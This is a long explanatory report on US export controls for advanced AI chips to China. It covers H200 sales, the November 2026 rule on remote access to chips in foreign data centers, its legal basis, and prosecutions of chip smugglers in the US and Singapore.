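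The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in China sales for the quarter that ended on October 25, and much less the quarter before. That $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip, which is implausibly low. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 in China's unofficial market in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 per company much better. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

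Even the $2.4 billion may not all come from H200s. Eastland and Ford attribute all of it to that chip, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's figure covers all licensed Hopper chips. A 25% charge on the full amount would have brought the government about $600 million.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. BIS had announced its rule on remote access the day before, and Nvidia was in a scandal over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive. The licenses remained valid, so neither BIS nor Congress had to act for the sales to stop.

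### Whether to sell

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Engineers who build their models with Nvidia's software find it hard to switch to Huawei's chips, and each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped controlled sales of the H200 would slow China's push for its own chips while the United States kept newer generations to itself. The revenue also helps American companies pay for their next designs. Kessler defended the January rule on these grounds, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

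Opponents reply that the H200 gives China a chip it cannot make in quantity. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that Huawei's planned 910D processor was a step backward from the 910C, because Chinese factories could not match the 910C at scale without chips made illegally abroad. Moolenaar's earlier letter estimated that Huawei's Chinese manufacturer would produce only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025. BIS approved more than four times as many H200s and MI325Xs in about five months. Moolenaar would judge such sales against what China can mass-produce rather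 than against America's best chips.

The two sides disagree most about whether selling chips slows Huawei down. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argues that even limited sales relieve China's shortage and give it time to switch to domestic chips. Beijing's conduct supports this view. Chinese officials reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running them. That would supply the training chips Huawei cannot yet provide while protecting its market for chips that run models. Reinsch argued in 2025 that China was determined to develop its own technology whether or not the United States sold it chips. He worried more that the payment would lead companies to believe they could buy the regulation they wanted.

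Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, however. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Those cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules, so they can keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software without the United States allowing H200 sales.

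## Renting chips through the cloud and the November 2026 remote access rule

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting them in data centers outside China, which American rules mostly did not restrict until November 2026. Renting also gave them access to better chips than they could buy. BIS has a presumption of denial for licenses to sell Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China, but a Malaysian data center could buy B200s without a license and rent them to a company in Beijing.

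The chip rental business grew quickly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but Chinese companies had little need to smuggle chips if they could rent the same computing power, apparently legally.

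### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer, so the EAR do not cover the service. This follows from how the law defines an export, because the chip stays where it is while a customer in China sends instructions and receives results over the internet. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts.

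Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* points out that BIS decided in 2004 that operating a controlled machine does not by itself give a customer the technology for its "use", which the EAR also control. BIS said a foreigner receives that technology only by getting the information needed to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish the item. A cloud customer only operates it. BIS similarly said that a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

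These opinions concern what the customer receives. They contain no assurance that a supplier could ship chips to a data center regardless of how the data center planned to use them, and BIS later relied on that difference.

### Partial controls before 2026

An American cloud company could still violate the EAR, which require Americans to get a license before knowingly helping anyone with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS said in 2009 that providing remote access would not by itself violate this restriction. Export Law Blog notes that the operator would have to know directly about such a use, and that the restriction does not apply to foreign operators because they are not "U.S. persons."

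In May 2025 BIS applied the same idea to AI. Its guidance covered Americans who support the training of models for companies from China and other embargoed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Mondaq reported that BIS could also add foreign companies, including data center operators, to the Entity List for training a Chinese company's model if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS was threatening to use a power it already had, and the threat did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

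BIS could also restrict remote access through license conditions, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. This avoids the question of whether BIS can regulate a service, because the buyer accepts the conditions in return for the hardware. But it doesn't work for chips that need no license.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the emergency powers law IEEPA and two executive orders. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and the Department has not finalized the rule. Identifying a customer would not by itself have stopped a rental, and the proposal would not have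 covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

ECRA covers exporting an item, reexporting it and transferring it within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access, which means using a controlled item over a network from another location. BIS could then require a license for that use, even if no one moved or transferred the chip. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law as of November 2026, according to WilmerHale.

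The bill would cover some cases that BIS has trouble reaching with its existing powers. If a Chinese company rents chips in a US data center, such as one in Virginia, export controls do not apply because the chips were never exported. Chips that reached a foreign data center years ago and have served Chinese customers ever since are also hard to control, because there is no new shipment to license.

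But the bill would only authorize controls on remote access, leaving BIS to decide whether to write any and when to drop them. The bill would make a rule on cloud access much easier to defend in court but no harder for the next administration to repeal. Congress has also taken up remote access in the 2027 defense bill.

### What triggers the November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. In this section, covered companies are those with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and those whose ultimate parent is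 there, such as ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore.

The new control applies to 3A090 chips, the 4A090 computers that contain them, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold by itself is exempt.

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips. National Law Review calculated the equivalents for newer hardware, including Nvidia's large racks of Blackwell chips.

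| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit, less than half of what the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive each year under its exception for small orders. Large data centers have tens of thousands of chips. BIS said it wanted to prevent the use of enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

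Even so, a customer can do a lot of computing on 750 H100s by keeping them longer, because TPP measures the chips' speed, not the length of the rental. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same work would take about five months on 750 H100s, and no supplier would need a license. The threshold therefore slows the training of a model that size, and it limits the newest models much more because they need far more computing power.

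The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies use, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing it. It is less clear whether the operator would cross it by renting 400 each to two unrelated Chinese companies. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all covered companies receive, which would put the operator over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount a single company receives, and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A cautious operator would add up the use of all covered companies.

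### Linked data centers and indirect access

The rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centers" to keep operators from avoiding the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings may be in different countries.

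Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden.

| Site | H100s rented to the company | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 500 | 7,915,000 |
| Sweden | 400 | 6,332,000 |
| Both, if linked | 900 | 14,247,000 |

If the sites are independent, each is below 12 million and no license is necessary. If they are linked, the total is above 12 million, and anyone supplying chips to either site with knowledge of the arrangement needs a license. Deciding whether they are linked is the hard part. Almost any two data centers can exchange data over the internet, so a connection alone can't make them linked. An operator that assigns jobs to both sites from one shared pool probably has linked data centers. Keeping separate accounts, storage and job queues gives an operator a better case that its sites are independent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule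 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for covered companies separate from everyone else's.

The definition looks weaker when the customer splits the rental. A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators and coordinate the work itself. Each operator would see a rental of about 7.9 million TPP and might not know about the others. Training one model across distant sites is slower than training it in one building, but many jobs, such as generating text for users, are easy to divide.

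The rule also covers customers that stand between the data center and a covered company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that a supplier needs a license if it has reason to know that the data center's customer is training models for a covered company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. The last condition is broad. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 1,000 rented H100s in Norway and licenses it to a Chinese carmaker. On a literal reading, whoever sold the chips to the Norwegian data center may have needed a license, even though no Chinese company used them. BIS may not intend this result, but a supplier would have to ask before assuming that.

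### What a supplier has to find out

A chip seller usually knows which data center is buying its chips but may not know who rents them. BIS therefore expects a seller that says it lacked knowledge to be able to produce information about how the data center screens its own customers, including whether persons from covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them. BIS included control as well as ownership so that a company could not avoid the rule through a restructuring or spinoff. This goes further than the Affiliates Rule, which was based only on ownership shares.

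If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The 2025 foundry rule has a similar presumption. In both cases, BIS had found that a seller could honestly say it did not know.

When a supplier ships chips without a license, it must also notify the recipient in writing that using them later to serve covered companies above the threshold will require BIS's authorization. The notice creates a record that makes it hard for a data center operator to claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

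BIS will review license applications case by case and allows no license exceptions. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider. The standard is still more favorable for renting chips than for buying them. A Chinese company that wants to own B200s in Norway faces a presumption of denial, which does not apply to a Norwegian data center that wants to rent them to the same company.

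### Chips that are already abroad

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent were in place before the rule. To cover them, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. If a data center operator in Norway bought 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license for that change, even though the chips haven't moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if that company took no part in the original import. American companies that operate data centers abroad get no exemption.

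An operator that was already serving Chinese customers has not changed anything, so it has made no transfer. But a data center that was providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify the prohibition such an operator would be violating. This is probably because there is none. BIS is threatening to stop the operator from getting more chips, which it can do whether or not the operator has broken a rule.

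A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS also left "significant volume" undefined for this purpose, although 12 million TPP is the natural reading. BIS has not said what happens to an operator that applies promptly and is still waiting on day 91. Operators must obtain a license by the deadline, not just apply for one, so a slow decision could hurt an operator that applied promptly.

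### The exception for recommender systems

Some of the largest Chinese users of foreign data centers run social media and shopping apps, which use AI chips to choose what to show people. BIS decided that these recommendation systems do not pose the same threat and exempted computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has made.

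A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify for the exception, so a shopping app that writes product descriptions would need separate chips for that work. The exception is also hard to enforce because a customer can use the same H100 to rank videos and to train a language model. The operator can see how heavily the customer is using the chips, but may not be able to see what for.

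Katten found a contradiction in BIS's document. Section 744.24 requires no license for a qualifying system, but BIS said in the explanation preceding the regulatory text that operators serving recommender systems could continue for 90 days and would then need a license. The regulatory text normally prevails, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it. BIS published the rule before taking comments, which risks mistakes of this kind. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

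### What BIS says the law already was

BIS also announced a new reading of a control that, since November 2023, has required suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says that "for" also means "on behalf of." In its view, the control has always applied to chips for a data center if such a company was the real purchaser or used more than half of the computing power remotely.

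This older control, as BIS now reads it, has no minimum number of chips, so it covers some small data centers that the new control does not. The table shows how both controls apply to H100 shipments to a data center outside the United States.

| H100s in the data center | H100s a Chinese company uses | New control (over 12 million TPP) | 2023 control, as BIS reads it (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
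| 10,000 | 700 | No license | No license |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | License | No license |
| 1,000 | 600 | No license | License |
| 1,000 | 900 | License | License |

The license review standard probably differs too. BIS generally applies a presumption of denial to chips going to covered companies, so an operator whose main customer is Chinese may be much less likely to get a license than one with a larger data center where the same customer is not the main one.

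Past sales could have serious consequences for suppliers. BIS advised companies that had violated the 2023 control to disclose the violations voluntarily. A supplier that shipped chips in 2024 to a Malaysian data center built for one Chinese tenant, on the common understanding that renting was legal, may now have to decide whether to report a sale it did not consider a violation. Every shipment since the control began is still within the five-year limit for civil penalties.

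The interpretation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is easy to accept for purchases. If a Chinese company pays for chips that someone else receives, the chips are for the Chinese company in any ordinary sense. The interpretation is much weaker for rentals. When BIS created the control in 2023, it also asked the public how to address Chinese companies' use of rented computing power, which suggests it did not think the new control already did so. In May 2025, it described supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for prohibited weapons and military intelligence uses. If many of those sales already needed a license because of who was renting, BIS would have had strong reason to say so. The 2023 regulation also does not contain the 50% figure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data center arrangements "contestable".

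A company accused over an old sale could reasonably argue that it lacked fair warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit threw out a fine because the agency had not given fair warning of how it read its own regulation. The argument is constitutional, so ECRA's exemption from the APA should not block it. A criminal case would be even harder to bring because prosecutors must prove that the company willfully broke the law. BIS may gain more from the threat of enforcement than from any case, because companies that have something to disclose will be reluctant to challenge the new rule.

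### Licenses for five more countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Shipments to about 40 other countries already required one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it will weigh the effect on American security, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether the country cooperates on enforcement.

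Shipments to these five countries need no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead file monthly reports on what it shipped, in what quantity, and to whom. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption gives BIS information about shipments and spares it many applications, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If Microsoft rents more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company, the data center rule applies in full.

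The United Arab Emirates gets better treatment under a separate July 2026 rule. Most chips going there need a license, but BIS presumes approval, and some preapproved organizations don't need one.

BIS also tightened the foundry rule to stop Chinese companies from having their own chips made abroad. A low transistor count no longer exempts a processor if its designer is from the five countries, D:5, or two other country groups, unless the designer is approved or authorized. The change also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight points out that designers based in Israel cannot become authorized, so those that are not approved face immediate disruption.

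### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". On its face, section 744.24 works as export controls long have, by requiring a license to ship an item when the supplier knows of a dangerous end use. ECRA directs Commerce to identify such end uses. The 2022 supercomputer control likewise restricted chips because of the machine they would go into. Section 744.24's license requirement applies to the hardware, which is subject to the EAR wherever it is, and selling computing time does not by itself require a license.

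ECRA also helps BIS by defining an in-country transfer to include a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Congress therefore evidently expected that an item could need a new license without crossing a border. An operator that bought chips to serve European banks and then rents them to a Chinese AI developer has at least arguably changed the chips' end use.

The objection is that this description is a technicality, because once the chips are in Norway, the act that requires a license is renting them out, and the customer receives no commodity, software or technology. Jones Day describes these as licenses "based on services provided through the use of items". An operator could argue that it bought the chips to rent them out and still does. It could also argue that a remote customer is not an end user, because the EAR define an end user as the person who receives and ultimately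 uses an item, and the customer never receives the chip.

BIS's past positions strengthen this objection. According to Export Law Blog, the 2009 opinion relied on statutory terms that Congress reused in ECRA in 2018. Courts sometimes treat such reuse as a sign that Congress accepted the agency's reading. BIS had also advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

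The argument from the pending bill is probably less damaging than it looks. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Changji Esquel*, and an agency can reasonably want a statute that removes doubt about a power it already has.

The parts of the rule are best judged separately. BIS has strong legal authority to require a license for a new shipment to a data center that will serve Chinese companies. Such a shipment is an export with a known end use, and the 2009 opinion did not address it. The five-country requirement is an ordinary control on destinations. Treating a new customer as an in-country transfer is a plausible but disputable reading of ECRA's definition. The 90-day deadline is the weakest part if BIS means it as a legal duty, because an operator that continues as before has neither exported nor transferred anything.

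A weak legal basis may not matter much in practice. Under the *ultra vires* test, a challenger would need a clear and mandatory prohibition in ECRA, and the statute omits controls on services rather than prohibiting them. An operator charged with making an unlicensed "transfer" could get closer review, since a judge might interpret the definition independently. But the operator would have to break the rule first, and BIS could avoid that review by using the Entity List instead of a penalty.

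### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies often write rules the White House wants, but they rarely announce that someone else wrote them. WilmerHale took the statement as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule at all.

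This is unlikely to make the rule invalid. ECRA gives its powers first to the President, who is to rely on the Commerce Secretary and other department heads, and BIS issued the rule in its own name. ECRA's exemption from the APA would also block most complaints about how the government reached its decision. A defendant might still cite the statement to argue that a judge should give BIS's expertise less weight, since BIS did not claim the reasoning as its own.

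The effect on enforcement could be larger. BIS will decide the license applications, investigate suspicious data centers and answer companies' questions. If its leaders did not want the rule, they could weaken it considerably without amending it, for example by approving most applications under the case-by-case standard. The officials who ordered the rule could also lose interest or be replaced. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS wrote itself, did not survive a change of administration.

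### Enforcing the rule on foreign operators

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but can't see a remote login. Before the rule, Export Law Blog asked how BIS would ever know that Chinese companies were using a server farm in a distant country. The operator can learn a good deal about its customers from bills, account records and network traffic, but BIS has no general right to inspect those records abroad, and an operator that profits from a Chinese tenant has little reason to volunteer them.

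BIS therefore relies mainly on the operator's need for more chips. A data center that won't disclose its customers creates a presumption against its supplier, and a supplier such as Dell or Nvidia has too much to lose to ignore that. BIS can also send a supplier an "is informed" letter requiring a license to supply a particular data center. In serious cases, it can put the operator on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to it. None of these steps requires help from foreign courts or police.

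How well this works depends on the operator. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, borrows from American banks and has American customers has strong reasons to comply. Its lenders may also help enforce the controls, since Katten advises them to write export control promises into their loans. The hardest operator to reach is a small company that already has all the chips it needs, no business in the United States and one large Chinese customer. It can run those chips for years, and BIS could block spare parts and replacements only after noticing the company.

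A customer acting as a front is even harder to detect. If a Singapore company with no visible Chinese owner rents 2,000 H100s and passes the results to Beijing, the operator's screening may find nothing wrong. The rule covers this arrangement, but it applies only to those who know or should know about it. The supplier is further removed from the customer and depends on what the operator tells it.

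BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a worse status under the export rules. These threats could persuade Malaysia or Thailand to check their own data centers, which they can do far more easily than BIS can. But the threats could also push those countries toward Chinese suppliers, as companies complained the AI Diffusion Rule would.

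### The case for leaving the cloud open

A rented chip stays outside China. If a customer turns out to be working for the Chinese military, the operator can close the account that day, but nobody can cut off access to an H200 that is already in Beijing. Renting also leaves records of who used how much computing power and when, and the rent goes to American and allied companies. Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, as supporters of the H200 sales want, without China getting the hardware.

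If the United States stops Chinese companies from renting chips through the cloud, they will have more reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers, and the American government will know less about what they are doing. Even a Norwegian data center operator with no Chinese customers must now document its screening to buy American chips, which gives it some reason to consider other suppliers if good ones appear.

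Renting chips is a much better safeguard when the customer runs models than when it trains them. Running a model takes chips every day, and the operator can end the service at any time. But a company that rents chips for five months to train a model can copy the weights to China in a few hours, and closing its account afterwards does not recover them. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on weights.

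This suggests a narrower control that would restrict only large training jobs, but BIS did not choose it. Except for recommender systems, the 12 million limit applies equally to a company training a new model and to one answering customers' questions with an old one. A narrower rule would require operators to tell these uses apart, which is difficult, though BIS already expects something similar of them for recommender systems. The limit is also hard to reconcile with BIS's other decisions. Earlier in 2026, BIS approved 150,000 H200-class chips for ByteDance in China, almost 200 times as many as ByteDance can now rent abroad without a license.

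## Prosecuting chip smugglers and fining companies

Under section 1760 of ECRA, anyone who sends advanced chips to China without the required license can face criminal prosecution by the Justice Department, a civil penalty from BIS, or both. The two differ mainly in what the government must prove about the violator's state of mind.

### Criminal and civil liability

To convict someone under ECRA, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was willful. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation prohibited it. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving willfulness or, for most violations, knowledge. It can therefore fine a company for an honest mistake, as it did when FedEx's screening software missed names on the Entity List.

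| | Criminal case | Civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Justice Department | BIS |
| State of mind | Willful | Usually irrelevant |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | About $374,000 (2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Maximum prison term per violation | 20 years | None |
| Effect on future exports | Loss of export privileges for up to 10 years after a conviction | Loss of licenses and export privileges |

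For a large sale, the civil fine can be far greater than ECRA's criminal fine. A seller who ships $100 million of goods without a license faces a civil penalty of up to $200 million, but a criminal fine under ECRA of at most $1 million. Prosecutors can seek more under general federal law, which allows fines of up to twice the gain from a crime and lets the government confiscate the proceeds. They also tend to add charges of smuggling, fraud or money laundering.

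Prosecutors have a hard time proving that a careless seller acted willfully, but willfulness is much easier to prove if the seller lied. Smugglers use false paperwork and fake customers to avoid detection, and these are also the best evidence that they knew they were breaking the law.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* puts the number of chips at more than 7,000. Hsu and Hao Global falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and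 where they were going, and received more than $50 million from China to help pay for them.

In Atlanta in February 2025, BIS investigators seized a shipment whose paperwork misdescribed the goods. At a New Jersey warehouse, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. Prosecutors say the workers took instructions from Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company. They charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to 10 years in prison. They charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, with conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years. Yuan allegedly discussed giving the authorities a false story to get detained chips released.

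Both men were in custody when the government announced the case in December 2025, while Hsu remained free on bond. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for February 18, 2026. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the investigation.

The Justice Department announced Hsu's plea on the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Hsu's shipments would have been illegal even under the January 2026 rule, because he had no license and met none of the rule's conditions on testing and customers. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that a government that allows some sales has more reason to prosecute smugglers, whose chips "disappear into unknown end-uses". But a defense lawyer can now argue at sentencing that chips the president lets Nvidia sell to China cannot be very dangerous.

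### The Super Micro charges

The largest American case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Each faced one count of conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts that carry up to five years each.

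Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for itself and then send them on to China in unmarked boxes. That company spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, which is the figure in most headlines. The only diversion prosecutors valued took place over a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The total value of the diverted servers is presumably between the two figures.

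When the Justice Department announced the charges, it described how the group fooled inspectors but not what first made investigators suspicious. When Super Micro audited the Southeast Asian company in August 2025, the auditors saw a warehouse full of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. The group later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing them. The indictment also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Visiting the customer's warehouse is one of the main checks that a seller or BIS can make after a sale, but the group could defeat it with replicas and new labels. That weakness is one reason Congress has considered requiring chips to report their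 location.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including obstruction of justice, under a deal with prosecutors. The court will not sentence him until September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to start (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That timing would fit an agreement to testify but does not prove that there is one. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defense disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The trial may also test the chip rules themselves, since a defendant can argue that a rule exceeds the authority ECRA grants. Hsu and Sun gave up most of their opportunity to make that argument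 when they pleaded guilty.

Super Micro is not a defendant, a point it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026), and its chief executive has called it a victim. In August 2026 its board announced that an internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company's record gives some reason for caution. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board member reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already running. The Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded documents about customers, and in July 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning.

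To impose a civil penalty, BIS would have to show that unlicensed exports took place and that Super Micro was responsible for them, but not that anyone at headquarters knew. The maximum penalty for the $510 million alone would be about $1.02 billion.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not generally enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors charged people there with lying to the server makers. The case began with an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth individual charged in relation to the case involving fraud* (2026) reports that police have investigated 22 individuals and companies since February 2025.

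The main defendants are three officers of the Aperia group of companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that were really for someone else. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly made similar false statements to Super Micro for another company. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

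The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 money laundering charges, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Shi was an officer of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, citing Singaporean media, puts their value at more than US$100 million, or an average of roughly $109,000 per server. A server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, so many of the 917 may have held weaker chips or fewer of them. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and have traced them as far as Malaysia.

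Under fraud law, prosecutors have to prove that Aperia lied about the end user, but they don't need to trace the servers any further. The suppliers' emails and order forms may be enough to prove the lie. This approach works less well if the supplier took part in the lie. Super Micro is an alleged victim in Singapore, but its co-founder is accused in New York of arranging false end-user documents, so a defense lawyer could ask whether its sales staff were really deceived. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that in November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating Super Micro too and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputed.

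By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The four people charged earlier had not entered pleas as of July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money*. Shi and the two companies return to court on January 4, 2027. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, put about S$38 million (US$29 million) in criminal proceeds toward a S$55 million house, which the police have barred him from selling.

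### How much of the smuggling the authorities catch

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total is inferred from the smuggling that has come to light. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Using public evidence such as press reports about smuggling networks, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the median is a rough guide at best.

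In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in the three months after the United States stopped sales of the H20. Hsu's chips were worth about $22,900 each ($160 million divided by 7,000), and the unofficial price of an H200 server in late 2025 works out to $37,500 per chip. At those prices, $1 billion buys roughly 27,000 to 44,000 chips, or 107,000 to 175,000 a year at the same pace. The annual range is close to Grunewald and Fist's median, though those three months may not be typical of a year.

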